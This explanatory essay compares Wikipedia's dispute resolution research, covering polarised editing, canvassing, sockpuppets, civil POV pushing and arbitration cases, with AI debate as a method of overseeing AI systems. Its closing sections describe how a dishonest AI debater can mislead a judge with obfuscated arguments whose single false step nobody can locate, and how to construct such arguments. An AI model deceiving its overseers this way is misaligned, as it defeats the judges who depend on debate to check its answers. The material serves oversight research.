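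Cho and colleagues studied whether summaries could make this easier. They interviewed 14 Wikipedians, half of them administrators, who each read a real dispute, wrote a summary of it and then assessed one written by a language model. The participants looked for who said what, which sources and policies the editors cited, how they behaved, whether anyone broke a rule and how the discussion ended. The researchers deliberately told the model only to identify the dispute concisely, so the results do not show how well a model could summarize disputes.

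A good summary would be hard for a person to write too, because experienced editors can read the same exchange differently. One participant thought that everyone in a dispute about the article on February 29 had been civil, while another described one of the editors as "mean". Ten of the 14 participants, including all five who had read the dispute about French in Vatican City, also said they would open every link in a discussion to check the evidence for themselves.

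## Do opposed editors write better articles?

The best-known evidence that arguments between editors improve articles is *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, which Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues published in March 2019. They found that English Wikipedia's articles tended to be better when their editors came from both ends of the American political spectrum. But the finding is a correlation, and other research suggests that articles on US politics become more moderate mainly because the most partisan editors contribute less, and only slightly because editors change their views.

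### How the study measured politics and quality

Shi and colleagues took every edit to English Wikipedia up to 1 December 2016 and selected about 232,000 articles on politics, social issues and science. They had no record of editors' politics, so they inferred it from which articles each person edited. They used Wikipedia's own categories to sort the political articles into those related to American liberalism and those related to American conservatism, then scored each of 605,359 editors from −1 (edited only the liberal group) to +1 (edited only the conservative group).

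Someone who has corrected one typo in an article about Ronald Reagan should not count as a conservative, so the score includes a correction for small contributions. If an editor added K bytes of text to political articles, and X of those bytes went to conservative ones, the estimated conservative share is:

(X + a) / (K + a + b)

The constants a and b act like neutral edits that every editor starts with. If both were 1,000, an editor who had added only 50 bytes, all to conservative articles, would have a share of 51%, which is almost neutral. An editor who had added 50,000 bytes to the same articles would have a share of 98%. The researchers rescaled this share to get the final score.

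An article's polarisation is the variance of its editors' scores. It is 0 if all the editors have the same score, whether liberal, conservative or neutral, and 1 if half of them are at each extreme.

To check the scores, the researchers surveyed editors about their politics. Wikipedia's community limited the number of invitations. In the first survey 118 of 500 editors replied, and in the second 100 of 327 did, but fewer than half of the editors contacted lived in the United States. Among 28 usable American replies, the score correlated at 0.35 with party affiliation, so it accounted for only about an eighth of the variation. Its correlation with how 41 Americans described their own ideology was 0.25, which could be chance. Conservatives may also have been less willing to answer. In the second survey seven people called themselves extremely liberal and nobody extremely conservative, and in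 a 2017 draft Shi and colleagues reported that only one of 27 editors with moderately conservative scores had replied to the first survey.

According to *Finding Wisdom in Politically Polarized Crowds*, an account by one of the researchers, many Wikipedians also doubted the measure because they expected liberals to spend their time correcting conservative pages and conservatives to do the reverse. If everyone did that, each score would have the wrong sign, but the variance would be the same and the main result would still hold. It would be more of a problem if some editors wrote for their own side while others corrected the other side's pages, because a group of like-minded people could then look polarised.

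Most Wikipedia articles have no human quality rating, so the researchers used a program that Wikimedia staff had trained on articles rated by editors. The program reads only the article and places it in one of six classes, from "Stub" to "Featured Article". It picks the right class 62.9% of the time and is within one class 90.7% of the time.

### The size of the effect

Shi and colleagues controlled for the articles' length, their numbers of edits and editors, the editors' experience and how far the group leaned to one side overall. More polarised groups had better articles in all three subjects. For politics, a one-unit rise in polarisation multiplied the odds of an article being in a higher quality class by 18.57.

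One unit is the entire scale, though, from complete uniformity to an even split between extremes. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. A rise of that size makes a much smaller difference under the same model:

| Subject | Articles | Odds of a higher class if polarisation rises by 1 | Odds if it rises by 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 20,947 | × 18.57 | × 1.12 |
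| Social issues | 162,085 | × 2.06 | × 1.03 |
| Science | 49,530 | × 1.90 | × 1.03 |

A realistic increase in polarisation is associated with modestly better political articles and very slightly better articles in the other two subjects. Groups that leaned to one side wrote worse articles in all three. The researchers also looked for a point at which polarisation becomes harmful, but found no significant relationship between polarisation and quality among the most polarised 5% of groups.

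### What happened on the talk pages

The researchers then analysed 205,744 talk pages to see how polarised groups argued. These groups wrote more. The most polarised third also covered a 5.6% narrower range of topics than the least polarised third, and their wording was 23.4% more varied. This is roughly what one would expect if two sides were arguing over a few contested points and each had its own vocabulary for them.

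Polarised groups were also less hostile, according to a program that detects toxic comments. Some survey replies may help explain this. Editors described bitter conflicts, often ending in bans, when one person tried to correct an article that a like-minded group controlled. Arguments between evenly matched sides went better. One editor recalled an intense dispute on a page about homosexuality but admitted that it left the article "in a better state".

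Polarised groups also mentioned Wikipedia's policies and guidelines more often. They most often cited neutral point of view and no original research, the same two policies that shaped Marta and Colin's argument about the trout. But the correlations with polarisation were very weak, at 0.10 for neutrality and 0.08 for original research.

### Did the rules cause the improvement?

The study could not test whether Wikipedia's rules turn political opposition into better articles, because every group in it worked under the same policies. James Evans, one of the researchers, came close to saying that they do in the University of Chicago's *Politically polarized teams produce better work, analysis of Wikipedia finds*, where he said that Wikipedia works because its culture lets people appeal to guidelines. That may be true, but editors may simply cite policies more often when they disagree more.

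Editors also choose which articles to work on. Those who stay on a page with political opponents may be unusually patient or well informed, and Shi and colleagues accept that randomly assigned groups might not do as well. They argue that this problem is limited because Wikipedia has only one article on each subject, so anyone who wants to influence what it says about climate change has to deal with the other side. This explains why opponents meet, but not which of them tolerate each other. Misha Teplitskiy, another of the researchers, suggested in the same University of Chicago piece that Wikipedia's well-known commitment to consensus may attract only people willing to cooperate.

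The quality measure is also a problem, because Wikipedians rate articles for comprehensiveness, writing, references and adherence to Wikipedia's own policies. A group that constantly argues about policy would probably rate well, whether or not its article is more accurate. Even a top-rated article can repeat its sources' mistakes, so the rating is a poor guide for designing a debate meant to find the right answer.

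In January 2026, *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), an overview of research on Wikipedia, still cited the result among the most exciting work on article quality, but did not replicate it. In September, *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) described earlier research in which talk-page discussion was associated with smaller gains in quality than editors building on each other's changes, although the better articles often had active talk pages.

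### Which disputes get worse

In *I Beg to Differ*, De Kock and Vlachos found that citing Wikipedia policy was more common in talk-page disputes that went to mediation than in disputes of the same length that stayed on the talk page. This is the opposite of what we would expect if appeals to policy helped editors settle their differences. The comparison covered 201 disputes that went to mediation and others that did not, drawn from a collection of 7,425. The researchers point to "wikilawyering", the editors' term for using policies as weapons, which can be a sign that someone will not compromise.

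This is compatible with the study of polarised groups. Editors probably cite policies most when they disagree about something important, and such disputes could both produce better articles and be harder to settle. So counting how often editors cite a rule is a bad way to find out whether the rule helps.

Editors' wording also helped predict whether a dispute would go to mediation. In the researchers' best model based on specific language features, "you" and similar pronouns were the strongest sign that it would (coefficient +3.64). Hedging, or wording that expresses some uncertainty, was the strongest sign that it would not (−2.48), and deference was another (−1.44). Disputes in which people grew more certain over time were also more likely to stay on the talk page (−0.92). The result for "you" fits Wikipedia's advice to comment on content and not on the contributor, although editors may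 just say "you" more when they are already tense.

None of these models predicted outcomes well. On a measure where a perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scored 0.12, a model using only toxic language scored 0.14 and the model using all the pronouns, hedges and courtesies scored 0.28. A neural network that also used the order of the comments and the edit summaries scored 0.40. Rude comments were a poor guide partly because some of them were useful. For example, an editor who challenges another's credentials may sound hostile but can help resolve the dispute.

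Avoiding mediation is also only a rough sign of success, since editors may give up or not know that mediation exists. When De Kock and Vlachos read 35 disputes and judged whether each was constructive, they agreed with this measure in 25. And mediation often succeeds, as it did in 237 of the 386 cases that the noticeboard accepted.

### Less bias, or different editors?

Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu have studied political bias in the text itself. They look for phrases that one American party uses more than the other, such as "death tax", a Republican name for the estate tax. An article's slant depends on whose phrases it contains, and its bias is the size of that slant, regardless of direction. Greenstein and Zhu (2018) point out in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* that their method does not require anyone to know the truth about each topic. For the same reason, it cannot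 show whether a less biased article is more accurate.

Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu compared 3,918 Wikipedia articles on US politics with Encyclopædia Britannica articles on the same subjects, using the June 2012 versions of both. The Wikipedia articles leaned further towards the Democrats and were more biased overall, but they were also longer, and bias per word hardly differed. The difference in bias almost disappeared among articles that Wikipedia editors had revised heavily.

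That looks like good evidence that repeated argument helps, but few articles get so much of it. In an earlier paper, Greenstein and Zhu found that articles with more contributors were more neutral, but most articles attracted little attention and changed only slightly from their initial slant. According to Wikipedia's article on its ideological bias, their 2012 study suggested that the average slant had moved towards the centre because newer articles leaned the other way, not because editors had corrected the old ones. The 13 editors interviewed for *Wikipedia in Wartime* (2024), who worked on articles about the Russia–Ukraine war, thought the main article on the invasion was fairly good but that less-watched ones, such as those on particular battles, could suffer from disruptive editing.

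Greenstein and Zhu then worked with Grace Gu to follow individual contributors. Their data covered more than a decade of edits to over 70,000 articles by more than two million registered contributors (Greenstein, *Wikipedia and Political Discourse*, Digitopoly blog, 2016). People tended to edit articles that slanted against their own views, much as the sceptical Wikipedians had predicted. *Ideological Segregation among Online Collaborators* (Greenstein, Gu and Zhu, 2016) reports that experienced contributors also became less extreme over time, and that those who started with the most extreme slant changed the most.

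An article can become more moderate because biased contributors write less or because they write with less slant. *Ideology and Composition Among an Online Crowd* (2021), the final version of the research, separates these two effects. Changes in who took part accounted for 80% to 90% of the moderation in content, and people changing their own slant accounted for the rest. Meeting extreme contributors from the other side seemed to play an important part in both. So arguments with opponents may well have improved the articles, but mostly by affecting who kept writing.

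### How Wikipedia turned against fringe views

In *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss*, Steinsson (2023) describes a similar process on a larger scale. The study followed the wording of the introductions to 63 articles on subjects linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism from 2001 to 2020. Steinsson sorted each version into one of five categories, from treating the fringe view as normal to stating in Wikipedia's own voice that it is wrong. The older articles moved towards the critical end, and no article moved the other way. Early versions of the homeopathy article reported what advocates and critics said, but by 2020 its first line called homeopathy pseudoscientific.

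The neutrality policy could be read in two ways. One camp of editors thought neutrality meant describing both sides of a controversy without judging between them, which was Larry Sanger's intention. A second camp thought it meant following the strongest sources and saying plainly when a view was false. The second camp won some important early disputes. Arbitration rulings on climate change in 2005 and pseudoscience in 2006 formally concerned behaviour, but most of the editors they punished were sympathetic to fringe views. Between 2005 and 2008, experienced editors, including many from the second camp, wrote new guidelines on reliable sources, fringe theories and medical evidence.

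Each victory made the next one easier because the winners gained experience and could become administrators. They could also take turns reverting an edit, while a lone opponent who reverted just as often risked breaking the rules. Some of the losers fought on and were banned, some left or edited less, and others adapted to the new interpretation. These departures mattered because even a minority can block a change under Wikipedia's consensus rules. In 2017 editors voted to stop using the Daily Mail, a British tabloid, as a source for statements of fact. Steinsson argues that earlier attempts to ban such sources had failed because of editors who were no longer there.

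Steinsson argues that neither the political shocks of 2016 nor an influx of new editors explains the change. It began long before 2016, and newcomers usually had to accept the established editors' interpretation or leave. Many veterans also kept voting the same way for years, which suggests that few were persuaded. This is a convincing account of how one side came to dominate, but nobody can observe what Wikipedia would have become if the losers had stayed. Steinsson also groups supporters of conservatism with supporters of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, which many conservatives would reject.

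In their study of polarised groups, Shi and colleagues found better articles where both sides took part, while Steinsson found that articles improved as one side disappeared. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the studies measured different things. Balancing liberals and conservatives may improve an article on taxation even if balancing doctors and homeopaths doesn't improve one on homeopathy. The polarisation score also appears to cover everyone who had edited an article up to 2016, so an article could count as polarised because two camps fought over it in 2006, even if one of them had since left.

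### Why this matters for AI debate

If Wikipedia's rules work by improving editors' arguments, they might also improve the arguments of two AI debaters. But much of the benefit could be lost if the rules work mainly by changing who takes part, because an AI debater cannot leave. A model assigned to defend homeopathy will defend it every time, however often it loses.

The two explanations overlap, since the rules help determine who leaves. An editor who has to find a source for every claim, and keeps failing, may eventually get tired and leave. This is useful on Wikipedia because the editors with the weakest cases have the most work to do. A language model does not get tired, so a rule that works by wearing people out would probably only make its debates longer.

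Training does select, in a way, because ways of arguing that lose become rarer. But this helps only if the judge is usually right, since training on bad verdicts would weed out good arguments. Wikipedia has had a similar problem. Steinsson notes that the Croatian edition lent credence to pseudohistory even though it had the same core rules as the English one.

Unlike people who study Wikipedia, AI researchers can run the same debaters on the same questions with and without a particular rule, then check the judges' answers against a key. Nobody can leave between the two conditions, so any consistent difference in accuracy has to come from the rule.

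## What happens when editors' aims differ from Wikipedia's?

Marta and Colin disagreed about the trout, but both accepted that the article should follow the published research. Some editors have other aims, such as improving the reputation of their country or a paying client, and they treat the rules as an obstacle or a tool.

A strong opinion is not a problem in itself. If Colin spends every evening looking for papers about warm water, he is biased, but he is also useful as long as he reports the papers accurately and accepts a wording that gives them due weight. He becomes a problem if he applies the rules selectively to get his way, for example by demanding page numbers for every sentence about parasites and none for those about temperature. He could also evade the rules, perhaps by opening a second account to support his own arguments.

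Wikipedia's page on gaming the system defines gaming as using policy in bad faith, by finding wording that seems to justify something the policy clearly does not support. An editor who makes the same argument sincerely is usually not gaming, but other editors cannot observe sincerity and have to infer it from a pattern of behaviour. Editors can also misuse the accusation. Wikipedia's page on wikilawyering asks accusers to explain briefly why the term fits, and says that being a stickler for policy does not make someone a wikilawyer.

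### Canvassing and the ban on Larry Sanger

Canvassing means recruiting like-minded people to sway a discussion. Closers should not count votes, but thirty recruits who all cite the same policy can still make a weak position look like a consensus. Editors may tell others about a discussion, but whether a notice is acceptable under Wikipedia's canvassing guideline depends on how many people they notify, how neutral the notice is, whether they chose them for their opinions and whether they acted openly. Marta could post a neutral notice at a WikiProject on fisheries, but she could not privately email twenty members of the anglers' campaign.

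Invitations posted outside Wikipedia are harder to police because the site's public record of edits does not cover what people write elsewhere. In Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026), the veteran editor Britta Gustafson explains that these invitations bring in a selected group and prevent oversight by other editors.

In June 2026 this rule led to an indefinite ban for Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger. He had proposed a group called WikiProject Intellectual Diversity, whose aims included widening the range of usable sources. While editors debated whether to approve it, Sanger linked to the debate on X, telling his 91,000 followers that many editors opposed the project and many supported it. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for 'Canvassing'* reports that when one follower asked about joining, Sanger replied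 that any answer might lead to a block. *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting 'anti-bias initiative'* (Bandler, 2026) reports that editors also objected to a podcast interview in which Sanger encouraged people who saw an anti-Hindu bias on Wikipedia to join the site and "learn how to play the game".

A member of the Arbitration Committee closed the discussion, finding general agreement that Sanger had canvassed off the site and was not there to build an encyclopedia. Many editors also thought that Sanger had in effect called for "outing", or publishing editors' personal information.

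Sanger denies all of this. He told Bandler that the rules allow recruiting for a project on social media, and that the post did not ask anyone to take a side or even to comment. He thinks certain high-ranking Wikipedians should have to disclose their identities, but says nobody should expose them against their will. In *I Co-Founded Wikipedia. Now I’m Banned for Life* (2026), he presents the ban as punishment for trying to fix a biased encyclopedia. Other critics see it the same way, including Matthews in *Wikipedia Co-Founder Blocked From Editing Pages After Pushing for Intellectual Diversity* (2026). Gustafson replies that proposing the project was not a bannable offence, and an administrator told 404 Media that editors had warned Sanger about similar behaviour two months earlier.

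The two sides mostly agree about what Sanger posted. The post was public and fairly neutral, but people who follow Sanger on X probably share his view of Wikipedia more often than other editors do, so the finding of canvassing seems reasonable. The finding that Sanger was not there to build an encyclopedia is more troubling, because it concerns his motives, and the editors who judged them included people he had criticised. The procedure was also careless. Ban discussions should stay open for at least 72 hours, but someone imposed the ban sooner, and administrators had to lift it and reimpose it later.

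A ban can follow the rules and still remove a dissenter. One editor in the discussion thought that anybody else would have been out "long ago", which would mean the community had been lenient towards Sanger. Checking this would require comparing his case with those of less famous editors who had advertised a discussion to a friendly audience.

### Sockpuppets and undisclosed paid editing

Colin could use a sockpuppet, or extra account, to fake a majority, continue a revert war after his main account reaches the limit, or return after a ban. A few trusted editors can check whether accounts share an internet address or similar technical details. Other editors look for habits the accounts have in common, such as an unusual phrase in edit summaries.

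Wikipedia allows paid editing, but its terms of use require paid editors to disclose who is paying them, and many don't. In 2007 Virgil Griffith built a searchable database that matched anonymous edits to the organisations whose networks they came from, and most of the edits it turned up were minor or harmless. In a much worse case in 2015, editors blocked 381 accounts belonging to a ring known as Orangemoody, which had been charging businesses to publish articles about them and then to protect those articles.

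An investigator can establish these offences without knowing anything about the article's subject, for example by showing that two accounts share a computer or that a company paid for an edit. The same is true of edit warring, since anyone can count reverts. Kriplean and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which reverts fell by half in the months after Wikipedia limited how often an editor could revert a page. That is a large drop for such a simple rule, though other changes may have contributed, since the analysis only compares reverts before and after. The effect of the rules against sockpuppets is harder to measure because nobody can count the sockpuppets that editors never found.

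Administrators can block accounts. The community or the Arbitration Committee can ban a person from the whole site, from one subject (a topic ban) or from interacting with a particular editor. A ban applies to the person, so returning under a new name is a further offence.

### How editors use policy to keep control

Kriplean and colleagues studied how editors use policies during arguments. They identified periods when activity on both an article and its talk page was at least one and a half times each page's monthly average. They sorted these periods into eight groups, according to whether Wikipedians had marked the article as controversial, whether it had "featured" status (the highest quality rating) and whether the discussion contained many links to policy. They drew nine periods at random from each group, except one that had only six, which gave them 69 discussions to read, each between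 10 and 100 pages long.

They use the term "power play" for an attempt by a person or group to claim legitimate control over an article. Seven kinds were the most common:

| Power play | What editors do |
|---|---|
| Article scope | A core group decides which topics belong in the article |
| Prior consensus | Editors present an old decision as final |
| Power of interpretation | One community's reading of policy overrides another's |
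| Legitimacy of contributor | Editors use a person's expertise or record to support or dismiss an argument |
| Threat of sanction | Someone threatens an opponent with a block or arbitration |
| Practice on other pages | Editors cite the way other articles handle a question |
| Legitimacy of source | Editors discredit the source that an opponent has cited |

In one discussion, a newcomer wanted an article on a scientific theory to cover its social and political side, and cited the neutrality policy and a guideline that tells editors to be bold. A veteran compared this to "a kid just out of high school arguing points of constitutional law". The veteran editors may have been right about the article, but that reply relied on seniority rather than on what the policies required.

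Editors also applied the same policy in different ways. In one article, they decided that calculating an average from published government figures would be original research. In another, an editor defended a conclusion that no source had stated by arguing that simple deduction isn't original research, and that interpretation prevailed. Anyone who knows the policies well can exploit this inconsistency. According to Wikipedia's page on misused policies and guidelines, editors often cite policies without considering whether they apply, a habit made worse by shortcuts such as "WP:POINT".

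Some editors can break rules openly because others value their work. Kriplean and colleagues describe a prolific contributor to a philosophy article who insulted a newcomer and threatened to leave if the newcomer's changes went ahead. A longtime editor who tried to mediate ended up apologising, and the newcomer gave in. The prolific contributor then promised to work on the article. The researchers conclude that Wikipedians tolerate abuse from people who reliably produce good articles because so few editors do.

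The sample came from the busiest discussions in 2006, so it cannot show how common power plays were on ordinary pages or how common they are now. Power plays are also not always dishonest. An editor can say that an earlier discussion settled the matter when defending a sound article against cranks or when defending a myth against historians, and an outsider has to check the sources to tell which is happening.

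### Patient advocacy

Wikipedians call polite but relentless advocacy "civil POV pushing", where POV stands for point of view. Imagine that Colin adds one well-sourced sentence about water temperature to the Lake Venn article every month. Now and then he shortens a sentence about parasites to improve the style. He thanks people for their comments and never reverts twice. After three years, Marta has stopped checking the page, and the article gives most of its space to warm water, although no single edit broke a rule.

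The result violates due weight, but an administrator can only see that by reading the research and comparing it with the whole article. The conduct process avoids such questions about content. Colin's opponents are also more likely to get into trouble than he is, because people who have argued with a polite obstructionist for three years sometimes lose their temper.

Editors can easily accuse someone of civil POV pushing, but the charge is hard to prove. In 2018 the Signpost reported on an arbitration case in which editors made this charge against K.e.coffman, who had removed a lot of material that Coffman considered flattering myths about German soldiers in the Second World War. An administrator pointed out that nobody had presented evidence of Coffman behaving badly towards the main accuser, whose own conduct several administrators found problematic. If the material really was mythical,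 Coffman was patiently repairing the encyclopedia. Persistence looks the same whether an editor is correcting errors or pushing a point of view, which is a good reason not to punish it by itself.

### The Holocaust in Poland

In February 2023 two historians, Jan Grabowski and Shira Klein, published the most detailed accusation of this kind in *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust*. They examined 25 articles and almost 300 talk pages, noticeboards and other discussion pages, and interviewed editors. They concluded that a small group of editors had spent years promoting a version of history favoured by Polish nationalists. In their view, the articles played down Polish antisemitism, exaggerated how much Poles had done to save Jews and inflated Jewish collaboration with the Nazis. They also blamed Wikipedia's administrators and arbitrators for judging how politely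 people argued without checking what their sources said.

Editors named in the essay denied distorting history and accused Grabowski and Klein of misrepresenting particular edits. They also objected that the essay repeated the complaints of a former opponent whom Wikipedia had banned for harassment. They argued that some of the edits had innocent explanations and that the essay ignored their work correcting articles.

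The Arbitration Committee opened a case on its own initiative, which is unusual. In May 2023 it banned three editors from the subject. Grabowski and Klein had criticised two of them, and the third had argued on the other side. The committee did not rule on the history. Klein was dissatisfied because she thought the main problem was misuse of sources, not incivility.

Since 2019, however, the committee had required articles on Polish history during the war to rely on peer-reviewed journals, academic books and publications by reputable institutions. In 2023 it added that if someone removed a source outside these categories, nobody could restore it without consensus on the talk page. These rules apply to everyone who edits the subject, including people who arrive after the bans. They also take less knowledge to enforce than a ruling on the history would, since an administrator can usually tell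 whether a book comes from an academic publisher. But they don't stop someone from misquoting an academic book, which other editors can only discover by reading the book.

### Israel and Palestine

The Arbitration Committee has repeatedly dealt with articles on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. To edit them, an editor must have had an account for at least 30 days and made 500 edits, which makes sockpuppets harder to create. In January 2025 the committee banned eight editors from the subject, including people on both sides.

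It also introduced a sanction for editors who work on little besides the conflict. Under this restriction, no more than a third of an editor's edits in any 30 days may concern the conflict. The numerical limit is meant to curb persistent advocacy, but a campaigner could comply by making trivial edits to unrelated articles, so administrators still have to judge whether someone is gaming it.

The best-known outside critic is the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American advocacy group that campaigns against antisemitism and defends Israel. The ADL has its own quarrel with Wikipedia's editors. Their discussion of its reliability, which was waiting for an editor to close it in May 2024, went against the group. Jewish Insider's *Inside the war over Israel at Wikipedia* (2024) reports that editors who tried to cite the ADL would now see a warning.

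In March 2025 the ADL accused at least 30 editors of working together to insert anti-Israel bias. ADL researchers said these editors appeared to coordinate their changes, removed citations to reputable sources and voted in tandem. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, condemned antisemitism but told reporters that its preliminary review had found "troubling and flawed" conclusions in the ADL's report, according to WLS-AM (2025). Despite its accusations, the ADL wanted Wikipedia "to apply its policies at scale", a spokesperson told Jewish Insider (2025).

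Editors who agree with each other may vote the same way without coordinating, especially when they watch the same pages. To show coordination, an investigator needs private messages or a pattern too close to be a coincidence. An advocacy group such as the ADL is also likely to count edits as biased when they depart from its own view of the conflict. The ADL may still be right, but its reports are closer to a case against the editors than to independent research.

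ADL's *Damage Done* (October 2026) followed up the accusation. According to a summary by Israel National News (2026), the ADL found that coordinated activity in the original group had fallen by about 95% after the first report, amid scrutiny from Congress and others. But it identified 19 accounts still shaping the subject, eight from the original group and 11 new ones. It said these accounts used subtler methods that were easier to defend under Wikipedia's rules: hedging factual claims, undoing other people's changes and rebuilding articles so slowly that no single edit attracted attention.

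That description fits civil POV pushing well, but it also fits ordinary careful editing by someone the ADL disagrees with. The ADL counted 229 articles that at least two of these accounts had edited, and found that the 11 new ones had made the latest edit on about six in ten. This is weak evidence on its own, because the latest edit may be a spelling correction, and busy editors often make the latest edit to an article.

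Each side believes the other is manipulating Wikipedia. In *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (2026), the opposing advocacy group Tech for Palestine accuses the ADL and its allies of exposing and intimidating editors and of pressuring the Arbitration Committee. Outside pressure could drive away honest editors as well as dishonest ones. Someone who fears exposure may choose a less contentious subject, which would leave the contested articles to people who care enough to accept the risk.

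### Does removing an editor repair the article?

Of the editors the ADL accused, Wikipedia had already banned six from the subject and three from the whole site, but nobody had systematically reviewed their work. The ADL found that 91% of one banned editor's work in six prominent articles, including those on Hamas and Zionism, was still there.

Wikipedia's rules make it likely that a banned editor's earlier work will remain. If an edit violates a ban, anyone may undo it without giving another reason, but edits from before the ban stay unless someone finds a fault in them. When editors broke up the Orangemoody ring, they blocked the accounts and deleted 210 articles, but those articles were mostly promotional and had few other authors. Deleting everything that a prolific editor had contributed to the article on Hamas would also remove accurate, well-sourced passages and damage other people's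 work that depended on them.

The 91% figure suggests that a ban by itself changes very little text. It does not mean that 91% of the work is biased. Other editors, including opponents, had plenty of time to change the work, and some of it may have survived because it was good.

One of the ADL's examples shows why a repair can be difficult. On 10 October 2023, three days after Hamas attacked Israel, an editor moved most of the material on Hamas's antisemitism, human shields and human rights abuses out of the main article into a separate one called "Criticism of Hamas". The main article was getting almost a million views a day. The move could have changed what most readers learned even if every sentence was accurate. It is a dispute over scope, like several that Kriplean and colleagues found. In one of those, an anonymous editor pointed out that most people will only type in the main title.

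An editor who wanted to reverse the move could not just cite the ban. They would have to show how much space good sources on Hamas give to these subjects, then persuade the other editors on the page. Bans may make that easier by removing opponents. Steinsson found that articles on fringe subjects became more critical over many years as defenders of those subjects left, but in those disputes the winning side had enough people who wanted to rewrite the articles. If none of the remaining editors has the time or desire to make the change, the banned editor's version stays.

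## How does AI debate work, and where does it break down?

AI debate, as Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, relies on two AI systems each having a reason to expose the other's mistakes, whereas Wikipedia relies on enough editors having the time and the will to read the sources. In theory, debate could let a judge settle questions far too large to examine in full. However, a debater can build a false argument whose flaw nobody can find. Researchers have designed protocols to counter this, but they work only for some kinds of argument.

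### One path through a tree of arguments

In the original game, neither debater has to lie, because each chooses its own answer and both may choose the same one. Many later experiments instead assigned one side the wrong answer. The debate should go on until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, even if the judge feels sure earlier. In the holiday example, a judge who stopped when they felt sure would have settled on Bali before hearing about the passport.

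If debaters have ten possible statements to choose from at each turn, a debate of six statements could go a million (10⁶) different ways, but the judge reads only one of them. That one path is informative because each debater has picked the statements most likely to win. If there had been a better objection to Bali than the passport, the debater arguing for Alaska would have used it. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. An amateur who could never choose the right moves can still count the score at the end, and a single game between two strong players is evidence about which of them opened better.

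The proposal therefore assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. A liar's story has to survive every possible reply, so the opponent needs to find only one that works. This assumption can fail if the judge already believes the lie, if the refutation depends on ideas the judge can't follow, or if the opponent isn't good enough to find the right reply.

### What the PSPACE result means

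Irving and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for how much debate could achieve. They replace the human judge with a program that never makes a mistake, but whose running time may grow only polynomially with the length of the question, for example as its square or cube. The problems that such a program can solve by itself form the class P. If one AI system may give the program a solution to check, such as a completed sudoku, the program can handle problems in the class NP.

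With a second AI system, the program can check whether some opening statement holds up against every reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every":

There is a statement x₁ such that, for every reply x₂, there is a statement x₃ such that … the judge says yes.

If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, perfect play in this game gives the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They include finding the best move in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

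One of the paper's examples is counting prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose a debater claims 78,500. It must also say how many of them are below 500,000, which fixes its count for the upper half too. At least one of the two counts must be wrong, and the opponent picks a wrong one. The debater then splits that half in the same way. After twenty rounds they are arguing about a single number, so the judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime, instead of testing a million numbers.

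The opponent has a much harder job because it must know which half contains the error, and in this example that means counting the primes itself. The theorem therefore assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when people debated physics problems, a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that the honest debater could not find. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

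Suppose an argument's conclusion depends on all 1,000 of its steps, and one is false. A judge who checks 100 steps at random will miss the false one 90% of the time. The honest debater may know from some other method that the conclusion is wrong, but can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere.

Now suppose that all 1,000 steps are true and a dishonest opponent insists that one is false without saying which. The judge again sees a long argument, a few steps that were correct when checked, and two debaters who disagree about whether to trust the rest. If the judge accepts the argument unless somebody identifies a specific flaw, dishonest debaters can win with obfuscated arguments. But if the judge rejects it whenever somebody alleges a flaw, honest debaters can't use long arguments at all.

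Wikipedia's verifiability policy similarly requires an editor who removes a properly cited claim to name a specific problem with it. That usually works because another editor can check the citation. Wikipedia also forbids editors from adding their own long chains of reasoning to articles. AI debaters could follow the same ban, but it would rule out most questions that nobody has written about, and supervisors will often need answers to those.

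Obfuscated arguments are easy to build. A debater who has to defend a false claim F can pick a statement A that neither side can settle, then assert both A and "if A, then F." Exactly one of these assertions is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The debater can split each assertion in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which one.

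Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. A quick test shows that a certain 617-digit number is not prime, but finding its factors is believed to be far beyond any existing computer. A dishonest debater could claim that the number is prime because it has no factor below some value X and none above it. To say which half of that claim is wrong, the opponent would have to find a factor. Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would work, since the honest debater could explain to the judge why failing to find a factor proves so little. In the physics problems, however, they found no similar way to expose a dishonest argument, because honest arguments were also long and a single error could undermine them too.

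The problem is worst when an expert's knowledge comes from experience. A physicist who has solved hundreds of similar problems may rightly be 90% sure of an answer, yet be unable to write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. AI systems also learn much of what they know from examples, so debate may fail to bring out some of their most useful knowledge.

### Making the debaters put numbers on their doubts

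One way to avoid the problem is to have the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved that an honest debater could then always win with a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that used exponentially many. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this version of the argument may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even if the system's own reasoning is short.

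Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to following a single path but gave the debaters different jobs. The prover answers the question, and the estimator estimates the probability that the answer is right. The prover then breaks its claim into sub-claims, and the estimator assigns a probability to each. Next, the prover picks a sub-claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that sub-claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly. The prover earns points if the estimator agreed with its original answer and if it correctly identifies the estimator's errors, and the estimator loses the same number of points.

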